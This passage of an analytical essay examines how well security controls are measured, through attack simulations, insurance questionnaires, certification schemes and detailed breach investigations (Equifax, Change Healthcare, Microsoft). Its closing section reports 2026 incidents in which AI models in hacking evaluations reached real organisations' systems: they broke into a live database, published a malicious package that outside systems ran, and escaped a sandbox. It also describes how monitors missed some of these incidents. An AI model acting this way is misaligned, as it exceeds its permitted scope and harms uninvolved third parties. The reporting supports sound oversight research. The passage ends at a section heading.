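If an intrusion takes five steps and controls block 69% of the techniques an attacker might use at each, an attacker who tries one technique per step succeeds 0.3% of the time (0.31⁵). With three different techniques to try at each step, the chance rises to 14%, and with ten it is 88%. These figures assume that the techniques succeed or fail independently and that nobody notices the failed attempts. A score of 69% is therefore compatible with either a very low or a high chance of a successful intrusion, depending on how persistent the attacker is and whether anyone responds to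 the early failures.

Simulations also lag behind attackers, because somebody has to discover an attack method before a vendor can imitate it. A network that blocks every attack in the library may have no defence against a new one. Herley's argument implies that a failed attack doesn't prove there are no weaknesses, and this also applies to tests of the safeguards on AI systems.

Simulated attacks are much better at finding broken controls. After CISA's team created the powerful new accounts unnoticed, the organisation learned that its alert was disabled and turned it back on. The team then repeated the action and the alert appeared on the defenders' screens, which confirmed the repair. Insurance data or a scan from outside would not have found the fault.

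## Questionnaires, certificates and audits

CISA's red team found the disabled alert by breaking into one organisation's network. An insurer with thousands of policyholders, or a government with thousands of suppliers, can't test each of them that way. It relies instead on what each firm reports about itself, on a certificate, or on an outside assessor's tests.

An attestation is a firm's own statement that it has a control. Certification adds someone else's review of that statement, and an independent audit adds tests of the systems themselves. Cyber Essentials, the British government's scheme of basic controls, has two levels that show the difference between review and testing. The table is based on the description in Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024).

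| Method | Object of the check | Checker | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation on an insurance form | Often nothing beyond the answers | Often nobody, until there is a claim | Each application |
| Cyber Essentials | Questionnaire answers and supporting documents | Outside assessor | Yearly |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | The same, plus tests on a sample of systems | Outside assessor | Yearly |

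### A disputed answer about MFA

In March 2022, the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed a statement about the company's use of MFA (Insurance Journal, 2022). The insurer Travelers then issued ICS a policy that took effect in April. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) reported that the policy covered $1 million and that ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May, apparently its second in two years.

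Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers alleged that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall, not its server or other systems. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers would not have issued the policy had it known. In August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the start, which left ICS with no cover. Because they settled, no court decided whether the statement was false.

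We can't tell from one case how common such statements are, but we can see why they may go unnoticed. Travelers learned of the problem only after an attack. If an insurer checks answers only after a claim, and 1.5% of policyholders claim each year (about Coalition's rate for 2025), more than 98% of wrong answers will go unexamined that year. Firms also had a reason to answer yes, since most insurers by then required MFA. Some wrong answers are honest mistakes. A company may have MFA on its firewall but not on other systems, and the person who signs the form may not know which systems lack it.

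Wrong answers also distort the rankings of controls that insurers draw from questionnaires. Suppose a control cuts claims by 80%, but a quarter of the firms that report having it don't have it. The claim rate among all the firms that report it will be 40% of the rate among firms without it (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4), so the control will seem to cut claims by only 60%.

### What an assessor can find

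Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, believed it already met about 90% of the requirements when it assessed itself for Cyber Essentials. When it later moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessment found faults, which the company then fixed. Marl is only one company, and Pye Tait Consulting chose it as a success story, but its experience illustrates what tests can add to a questionnaire.

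Testing a sample catches widespread faults more reliably than rare ones. If 5% of a large company's laptops lack a control and the assessor tests ten at random, all ten will pass 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the assessor tests 60, the chance that all pass falls to about 5%. But if only 1% of the laptops lack the control, all 60 will pass more than half the time, so a company with a few forgotten machines can pass an honest audit.

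A yearly test also provides little evidence about the months between tests. At the invented decay rate used earlier, a firm that had full coverage on test day and repaired nothing afterwards would average about 89% coverage over the year.

The Scottish Environment Protection Agency held a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate in December 2020, when it suffered a major attack that probably began with a phishing email. It was still recovering two years later. Cooper (2023) started from this case in *Mind the security gap*, a master's dissertation, and examined the scheme's questions and tests, surveyed large organisations and interviewed a former assessor. Cooper concluded that neither Cyber Essentials nor Cyber Essentials Plus gives independent assurance. The dissertation identifies weaknesses in the scheme's rules but doesn't measure how many firms hold certificates they don't deserve.

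Audits that only examine documents are even weaker. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) points out that a policy can describe a control adequately without showing that anyone has implemented it.

### Why 98.5% is not the scheme's effectiveness

Even a perfect audit would establish only that a firm has the controls, not that they work. The usual evidence that the five Cyber Essentials controls work is the 98.5% figure from the paper test described earlier. It comes from *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, who studied four small firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific business, a web developer and a hotel business. The firms were real, although *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* calls them hypothetical. The researchers examined each firm's systems and judged which vulnerabilities would still matter if the firm had all five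 controls in place.

They judged that the controls would fully deal with 95 of the 137 relevant vulnerabilities (69.3%), partly deal with 40 and do nothing about two. For 38 of the 40, the firm would have to wait for a software or hardware maker to release a patch, and could still be exposed until then.

Such and colleagues also assumed nearly perfect adherence, including prompt patching. In the formula R = c × w × e, this sets both coverage and the working share to 1. That seems optimistic, because in the Qualys data organisations had patched only 65% of the copies of known exploited flaws four weeks after CISA listed them. If all the controls were in place but worked only 65% of the time, the 69.3% would fall to 45%.

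The study also measured the share of vulnerabilities that the controls address, which is not the same as the share of attacks they stop, and it left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks. A firm could have every control in the scheme and still lose money when an employee pays a fake invoice. The study supports the narrower claim that the five controls address most of the flaws that unskilled attackers could exploit remotely with common tools.

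### Fewer insurance claims

Claims data avoid many of these problems because they come from real firms facing real attackers. The NCSC reported in 2023 that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than those with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The NCSC later put the figure at 92%. In October 2024, a UK minister cited the later figure in a speech and said the government could now prove the scheme works. The government repeated in a 2026 press release that the figure proves this.

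The figure doesn't prove this, because firms choose whether to get certified, and those that do may already care more about security. The two groups also get their insurance differently. The 92% comes from the provider of the free policy that smaller firms can get with their certificate. A certified firm may have accepted the policy only because it was free, while an uncertified firm with the same policy has presumably paid for it, perhaps because it expected to need it.

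The free policy pays out at most £25,000, and some certified firms told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had larger policies elsewhere. After an attack, these firms might claim on the larger policy instead, so certified firms could make fewer claims on the free policy even if they suffered just as many attacks.

The 92% reduction may also rest on very few claims. About 31,000 organisations held certificates in early 2024, and 55% of the users surveyed had taken the free insurance, which suggests about 17,000 policies. At At-Bay's older claim rate of 0.12%, those firms would make about 20 claims a year without the scheme's protection, and a 92% reduction would leave one or two. A single extra claim would then lower the reduction by about five percentage points. At Coalition's rate of 1.54%, about 21 claims would remain, so the estimate would be much more reliable. The difference between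 the two published figures, 80% and 92%, is also larger than it seems, because it means the remaining claims fell by 60%, although the scheme covered the same five areas throughout.

A difference this large probably reflects some real protection. But certification isn't responsible for all of the controls' benefit, because some firms would have had the controls anyway. When asked how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme, certified firms gave average scores of 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that the firms overestimated themselves.

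Suppose the controls themselves cut claims by 92%. Certification then reduces claims across all certified firms by about 70% if 80% of them would have had the controls anyway, and by about 37% if 95% would have. The reduction comes from the firms that would otherwise have gone without the controls, so even a scheme that mainly attracts careful firms could be worthwhile.

The government's evaluation doesn't show how many such firms there are. Pye Tait Consulting decided not to measure attacks, because they are rare and firms often don't disclose them. It surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, but did not match the two groups. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations without certificates were similarly confident about their own security, so confidence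 is a poor measure of protection.

The survey in the evaluation doesn't support the minister's claim, made in a speech the day the evaluation was published, that organisations that require certificates from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". Of the firms that used the scheme to manage supplier risk, only 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to say. The minister may have had other evidence.

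### ISO 27001

Larger companies often hold a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Cyber Essentials requires the same controls of every organisation, while ISO 27001 focuses on how each organisation identifies and handles its own risks. This flexibility suits organisations with unusual systems, but it makes the certificate less informative about any particular control.

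Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Some organisations may also have had good reasons for leaving out a control. Even so, customers can't assume that an organisation with an ISO 27001 certificate has all the basic controls.

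Research on share prices doesn't show whether certified companies go on to have fewer breaches. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that the companies' share prices rose by more than expected. Investors may have expected fewer breaches, but they may equally have expected more sales to customers who insist on a certificate. A useful test would compare breaches at newly certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies, starting some years before certification. Agrafiotis and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet scientifically measure the value of complying with such standards.

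### Hospitals that adopted security for show

Two organisations can own the same security technology and use it very differently. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues tried to detect this difference at more than 5,000 US hospitals between 2005 and 2013. They distinguished substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a technology into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it adopts the technology mainly to look responsible to regulators and the public. They compared symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker but no alarm.

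Angst and colleagues counted how many kinds of security technology each hospital had, such as encryption and intrusion detection, and matched the hospitals to 938 data breaches. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. In one group, having more security technology was associated with a growing likelihood of a breach, while in the other the likelihood stayed roughly flat after 2006. The researchers called the first group symbolic adopters, partly because its members tended to be smaller, for-profit and in smaller hospital systems, as their theory predicted.

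The result fits the idea that how hospitals use technology matters more than whether they own it, but the evidence is indirect because nobody observed how they used it. The model sorted the hospitals by their breaches, so it is unsurprising that one group did worse. Teaching hospitals were also more likely to fall into the substantive group, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

If the model fits the data, at most about 5% of hospitals can have been symbolic adopters. In the model, their yearly chance of a breach by 2013 was 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (2%) had a recorded breach that year. This looks more like a few hospitals with persistent problems than a common habit.

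How Angst and colleagues counted breaches also matters. When a hospital group had a breach, they recorded one at every hospital in the group, because most groups share patient records. This gave them 515 hospitals with a breach from 2005 to 2010. Other researchers had found 234 using the same databases without counting this way.

### Should governments require particular controls?

US law already required all the hospitals in the study to have a baseline of security, and Angst and colleagues correctly concluded that mandatory practices were not enough to prevent many breaches. This doesn't show that the requirements had no effect, because the study had no hospitals exempt from them for comparison.

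Woods and Seymour go further, arguing that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. In the studies they reviewed, how well a firm ran a control seemed to matter more than whether it had one, but a law can more easily require firms to have a control than to run it well. A rule to patch every flaw within a set number of days would also waste effort, since attackers never exploit most flaws. They would prefer governments to make good security easier, as the US does by funding the CVE list and the KEV catalogue. They also suggest that officials could track which system settings are associated with the most attacks, and that clear liability rules could cover makers of insecure software.

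One argument for a minimum standard is that it helps firms with almost no security controls. It can also help larger firms. One large company told Pye Tait Consulting that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. Requirements get firms to take part. When users gave their main reason for first getting a certificate, the most common answer, at 35%, was that a government contract required it.

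The formula shows why both sides can be partly right. Suppose a law makes a firm without MFA adopt it, but the firm puts it on only 70% of accounts and it works on only 70% of those. With an efficacy of 99%, the firm's average risk still falls by 49%, as long as attackers don't seek out the gaps. A firm that already had MFA on 90% of its accounts, working on 90% of those, would gain nothing from the same law. The effect of a mandate therefore depends mainly on how many firms start without MFA.

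A law requiring large firms merely to have MFA may change little, because adoption among Marsh McLennan's clients had already reached 90% to 100%. Smaller firms are more likely to lack basic controls. In a 2023 government survey cited by Pye Tait Consulting, only 20% of British businesses reported having all five Cyber Essentials controls, compared with 61% of large businesses. These figures are also self-reported, so the real shares may be lower.

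Few small firms get certified voluntarily. According to the UK government, the scheme issued 38,591 basic certificates in the year to June 2025. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted in 2024 that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held one. About 31% of large private firms had a certificate, compared with only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. A mandate would help the smallest firms most, but they are also the least able to pay for certification and the hardest to inspect.

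Specific requirements also make failures easier to punish. Woods and Seymour note that US states have no consistent definition of "reasonable" security, so a firm accused of negligence can argue about what it should have done. Travelers had a stronger case because ICS had signed a statement about a particular control. But ICS lost its cover after the attack, too late for the penalty to prevent it. The penalty could protect other firms only if they heard about it and checked their own answers.

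Regulators also have to decide how much freedom to give firms in choosing controls. Cyber Essentials doesn't let a firm substitute an equivalent measure for a required one. According to Cooper, Chris Ensor, a deputy director at the NCSC, explained that it is hard to judge whether a measure is equivalent and that the agency can't tell which assessors are able to do so. Fixed rules are easier to check, but they can force a firm to spend money on a control it doesn't need, and they go out of date.

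Britain may already have the records to measure the effect of requiring certification. Since 2014 it has required certificates for some government contracts, mainly ones that involve personal information or certain technical services. Researchers could compare how insurance claims changed among suppliers that had to get certified with how they changed among similar suppliers that didn't have to. The comparison would include firms that got certified only because they had to, which the current claims figures combine with firms that volunteered.

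## Investigations of individual breaches

A questionnaire or certificate records which controls an organisation should have. After a serious breach, investigators can sometimes work out what happened to each one, as official investigations of Equifax, Change Healthcare and Microsoft did in unusual detail. Each company had already bought, planned or required a control that could have stopped the attack or exposed it much sooner.

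### Equifax, 2017

Attackers stole personal data on 148 million people, nearly half the US population, from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. They got in through a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit records. The site used a version of Apache Struts, a common toolkit for building web applications, that had a publicly known flaw.

Patching was the first control to fail. In March 2017 the US government warned companies about the flaw, and Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people, telling them to install the patch within 48 hours. But the company's list of system administrators to alert was out of date, according to TechTarget's *What the GAO Report missed about the Equifax data breach*. The security staff also scanned the network for vulnerable copies but missed the one on the dispute site, which was still unpatched when the attack began on 13 May.

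Once inside, the attackers found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords. The House Oversight Committee (2018) reported that they used these logins to access 48 databases unrelated to the dispute site. They sent 9,000 queries and found unencrypted personal data 265 times, so about 97% of the queries found none. A monitoring system should detect a burst of failed searches like that.

Equifax had such a system. A device decrypted traffic to and from the site so that the intrusion detection tools behind it could inspect it. The device's digital certificate had expired, so by default it let traffic through still encrypted. The tools kept running but couldn't read it. Equifax renewed the certificate on 29 July, 76 days into the attack, and immediately saw suspicious traffic.

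Official reports agree that the device stopped inspecting encrypted traffic many months before the attack, but disagree about how long the fault lasted. The House committee gives 19 months, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says the fault began about ten months before the breach. A passage from the House report, quoted in the forum post *Chain of causality in Equifax breach*, dates the expiry to 31 January 2016. If that date is right, the fault lasted 18 months, more than 15 of them before the attack began.

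The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says that Equifax had let over 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, a part of UnitedHealth Group, processed about half of all US medical claims, according to The Record. The main public source for what happened inside the network is *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), the company's account of the attack, which UnitedHealth's chief executive gave to the Senate. On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised login details to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops. The portal didn't have MFA. The criminals moved through the network, copied data and, nine days after getting in, set off ransomware.

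Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) describes MFA as a company-wide requirement at UnitedHealth, but the policy may have allowed exceptions, in which case the missing MFA may not have been an oversight. According to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden, published by the Senate Finance Committee, Witty told the Senate that the policy was to have MFA on systems facing the internet. On the same day, he told a House committee that some older technologies might have other security controls to compensate.

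How to prevent a repeat depends on which explanation is true. If someone forgot the portal, checking every system against the policy would have found the gap. If the company had granted an exception, the portal might have passed the same check, and someone would have had to ask whether the compensating controls could stop a criminal with a stolen password. Witty's written testimony doesn't say what those controls were.

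UnitedHealth did contain the attack. It didn't yet know how the criminals had got in, so it cut all connections to Change's data centres, and Witty reported no evidence that the attack spread to the rest of the group. But the disconnection also cut off pharmacies and clinics that relied on Change to get paid. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers in early payments and interest-free loans.

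The account of what happened between the break-in and the ransomware is incomplete. Witty didn't say in his written testimony whether any system raised an alarm in the nine days before the attackers deployed it. The Record reported Wyden's complaint that UnitedHealth had not explained how access to one server let the criminals shut down the whole platform. Wyden was still asking for satisfactory answers later, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Demands Copies of Independent Audit Reports, Answers from UnitedHealth*.

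### Microsoft's cloud email, 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The best account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of government and industry experts that reviewed major incidents. It interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, several victims and competing cloud providers.

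When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that shows the mail server that the login succeeded. The identity system signs the token with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without logging in. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

A company can limit this danger by replacing its keys regularly, so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts, but staff still did it by hand for consumer accounts. After the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key was still valid in 2023. The responsible teams received no automatic alert about its age.

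Even so, the key should have worked only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a shared service that listed the signing keys for both consumer and business accounts. The company didn't adequately update the software meant to tell the two apart, so the business email system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Together, the stolen key and this flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on that email system.

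The State Department detected the breach, which Microsoft had not noticed, using a rule its security team had written to look for unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a detailed log available only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the day after first noticing it.

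When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a secret quantum computer, but it lacked the logs to determine what had happened.

### Six types of implementation failure

The failures in these cases fall into six types. One type, the bypassed control, is not strictly an implementation failure, but investigators need a category for attacks that succeed against a properly implemented control.

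| Type | Equifax | Change Healthcare | Microsoft and its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never installed:** nobody put the control in place | Encryption of the stored passwords | – | Alerts for old keys and for forged tokens |
| **Installed in part:** some systems have it and others don't | Patching, which missed the dispute site | MFA, which the portal lacked | Automatic key replacement, for business accounts only |
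| **Misconfigured:** present, but set up wrongly | Inspection device that let unread traffic through | – | Email system that accepted the wrong kind of key |
| **Decayed:** worked once, then stopped | Expired certificate, outdated list of administrators | – | Manual key replacement, stopped in 2021 |
| **Bypassed:** works as designed, but the attacker gets round it | – | Password check | Customers' own login checks |
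| **Alarm unheeded:** a warning reached someone who didn't act on it | – | Not known | Warnings to victims, some of whom took them for spam |

In the formula R = c × w × e, the first two types reduce coverage c. Misconfiguration, decay and unheeded alarms reduce the working share w. Only bypassing limits efficacy e, and in both cases it depended on another failure. The stolen password was enough because the portal had no MFA, and the forged tokens worked because the old key was still valid. Better versions of the controls these companies already had would have helped them little.

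Some of these classifications are debatable. Equifax's patch notice would count as an unheeded alarm if it reached the person responsible for the dispute site, but as decay if that person was missing from the mailing list. Microsoft's key replacement is also an imperfect example of decay, because someone decided to stop it. An automatic reminder can prevent a certificate from expiring unnoticed, but it would help less with a deliberate pause that nobody has been told to end.

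Incident responders mostly count how attackers got in, which doesn't show how common each type is. Verizon, for example, reports figures for exploited vulnerabilities and stolen logins. An exploited vulnerability could mean that a company never patched, that it missed one server or that no patch existed yet. A stolen login could mean that MFA was missing, incomplete or bypassed. Verizon also relies on cases that organisations choose to contribute, so even its shares for each route may not hold for breaches in general.

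### What a single case can establish

Case reports are good evidence of how a control fails. The Equifax investigation showed that an inspection device with an expired certificate neither blocked traffic nor raised an alarm, though an engineer might have expected it to do one or the other. Any company with a similar device can check whether its own would fail the same way.

Investigators can sometimes test the mechanism too. CISA tried to recreate the Microsoft attack. It couldn't forge tokens without the stolen key, so it generated its own and extracted email the way the hackers had. CISA concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log that the State Department's rule used. This is much stronger evidence of the log's value than the fact that the one victim known to have used it caught the attack.

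Case reports can't show how often a control fails or how many attacks it stops. Witty told the Senate that UnitedHealth repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. The company didn't define an attempt, and most were probably trivial. But if MFA on other systems stopped a few serious attempts, those didn't lead to hearings and so don't appear in case reports.

Investigating only breached companies can also make faults look more dangerous than they are. Suppose that 80% of large companies have expired certificates somewhere in their monitoring systems, and that these make no difference to the risk of a breach. Investigators who examined three breached companies would still find expired certificates at all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). To learn whether the certificates matter, they would have to inspect similar companies that had no breach.

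The same problem affects conclusions drawn from a chain of failures. The Board wrote that any one of Microsoft's failings might be understandable, but that together they pointed to an inadequate security culture. Yet an attack on a company with several layers of defence succeeds only if all the relevant layers fail, so investigators will find a chain of failures at almost any such company that suffers a breach. Suppose that 10,000 companies each face one attack and have four independent layers, each of which fails 10% of the time. On average, one company will suffer a breach, and investigators will find four failures there, even though its defences were no worse than the other companies'.

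The Board's criticism of Microsoft's culture is persuasive because it rests on more than the chain of failures behind this breach. The strongest evidence is that other cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. In addition, Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that a different state's hackers had got into its corporate email.

When a breach involves a chain of failures, it is also hard to say which control to buy. The Board lists several things that would have made the 2016 key invalid by 2023: continuing the manual replacement, finishing the automatic system, or having a control that flagged old keys. If any one of them would have been enough, each could be given full credit for preventing this breach. A company that can afford only one can't learn from this case which would prevent the most breaches in future.

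### Hindsight

House Republican staff called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable". The Board said that the Microsoft intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". TechTarget quoted Wyden as calling the Change Healthcare attack "completely preventable". All three statements are probably true, but nearly any breach looks preventable once investigators know which server, key or certificate mattered. Before the breach, that item was one of thousands that staff could have been checking.

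Microsoft stopped replacing keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage. A cautious manager could reasonably have paused it, since the theft of an old consumer key was then only a possibility. Leaving it paused for two years with no substitute and no alert is much harder to defend, and a reviewer could have criticized this in 2022 without knowing about the theft.

Hindsight can also make a decision look better because it turned out well. The State Department's team looks wise for investigating an alert that had produced false positives before. If this alert had also been false, the same work would have looked like a waste of a holiday weekend on a badly tuned rule.

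Comparing a company with others is the best protection against hindsight bias. If competitors had a control before the breach, expecting the company to have it doesn't depend on knowing what happened next. The Board made this comparison for cloud providers. The House committee's summary of its Equifax report doesn't make one, so readers can't tell whether having 300 expired certificates was unusual for a company of that size.

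### What lawyers keep out of the record

Investigators can use only what a company has recorded and is willing to share. In *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz drew on 69 interviews with experts to study how insurers and lawyers affect the response to breaches. Insurers often appoint a lawyer to direct the technical investigators. The lawyers often advise the investigators not to write down recommended repairs or produce a formal report, and they restrict access to any documents that exist. This is sensible for a client who expects to be sued, since the other side might obtain the documents and use them as evidence of negligence. But it can leave other companies with no report to learn from, and the victim's own staff may not get a clear list of what to fix.

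The Microsoft case shows a similar conflict. In September 2023 the company said in a blog post that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. When the Board asked about plans to correct the post, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose information protected by attorney-client privilege. It published a correction in March 2024.

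The Board otherwise praised Microsoft's cooperation, and the company told it much that was unflattering. Still, for those six months, customers who relied on the blog post would have thought Microsoft knew how the attackers got the key. A company's published account of its own breach is therefore weaker evidence than an account that outsiders have been able to question. Most of the public information about the Change Healthcare breach is this weaker kind of evidence.

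### Aviation, the Review Board and reporting rules

People who want better evidence about breaches often point to aviation as a model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents, can compel companies to hand over evidence, and is independent of the regulator. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have one less reason to say as little as possible. Aviation authorities also know how many flights there are, so they can calculate accident rates, and they collect confidential reports of near misses.

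Breach investigations lack most of the advantages of air crash investigations. A plane crash is hard to miss, but most of the organisations in the Microsoft case didn't know that anyone was reading their email until Microsoft or the authorities told them. Aircraft of one model are also nearly identical, so a repair that works on one should work on the rest, while no two companies have the same network. Attackers can also read a report on a breach and change their methods, unlike physical causes of crashes such as metal fatigue.

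The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest US equivalent. The government set it up in 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security, and the Microsoft review was its third. The Board couldn't compel anyone to testify, so it depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In January 2025 the department dismissed all of the Board's members, which halted its review of Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies.

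Reporting rules could fill part of the gap. Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to investors. They must describe its nature and likely impact, but they can leave out technical details that would hinder their response. These disclosures are therefore more useful for counting large incidents than for learning which controls failed.

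The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires organisations that run critical infrastructure to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Where applicable, the reports must describe the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited and the defences that were in place, which is the information needed to count failures by type. But the duty to report begins only once CISA has issued a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed the law's October 2025 deadline for the final version.

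Even complete breach reports would leave out organisations that had the same controls but no incident, so they couldn't show how much a control reduces risk.

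## Security failures at AI developers and evaluators

In 2026 several AI companies and one of the organisations that test their models had to explain their own security failures. None of the public accounts involves the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Most concern ordinary controls, such as a login page, a network setting or a contractor's account.

### Test environments with an open connection

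Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can hack. In a typical test, the model attempts a capture-the-flag exercise against an invented company on practice machines. It runs without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because the aim is to measure everything it can do. The test is therefore safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the first results. Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, the company found six in which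 Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, and grouped them into three incidents.

Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments, and the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access. Both companies believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without escaping from the environments.

In the most serious incident, four runs attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which fifteen outside systems ran in the hour or so before the registry's security software removed it. In the third, a model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

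By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic said the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the victims' ordinary controls had gaps too.

### The incident that the first search missed

The July count missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, in a set of runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

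Finding those four incidents again is a useful but weak check on the scan. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one probably catches more than half, but four cases are too few to show that it catches nearly all. The four incidents may also be easier to find than most, since earlier searches had already found them.

The incidents ran from January to July, so nobody noticed the open connections for about six months. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The six runs found in the first search were one in every 23,500 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Checking each practice machine for an internet connection before the test could have revealed the fault even if no model had used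 the connection.

### Layers that relied on the same belief

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It lists several missing layers: explicit limits in the instructions, a process for verifying that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a test.

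Some of the other safeguards were weak because everyone trusted the isolation to hold. Anthropic left its usual filters off because it believed the models couldn't reach real systems. It also told the models that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several layers of defence at once. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate layers would have made these tests look much safer than they were.

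A monitor can also repeat a mistake made by the model it is monitoring. Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the software-package incident, because they relied on that reasoning and misclassified the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught these behaviours reliably. This is encouraging, but Anthropic deployed those monitors after the incidents, and known incidents are easier to catch than new kinds.

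The last layer was the model's own judgement. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. It argued that the models had been wrong about their situation, arguably for good reason. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It took the evidence that the model had seen in the software-package incident and showed individual pieces to separate copies of that model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. Anthropic now blames the model's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

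Anthropic also tested one of the missing layers by replaying parts of the same incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had read the reminder three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. Three turns is a small part of the original run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic tested the reminder only near points where the model was already doing harm, so a limit stated at the start might work better. Even so, written limits seem to be a poor substitute for closing the connection.

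Most of these findings still come from Anthropic alone. The company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, which the two can extend. It had not published its findings by early December 2026. A report METR published about Anthropic on 5 November was a separate study of the company's AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR reported sooner on the OpenAI case, publishing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

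### A disabled login at METR

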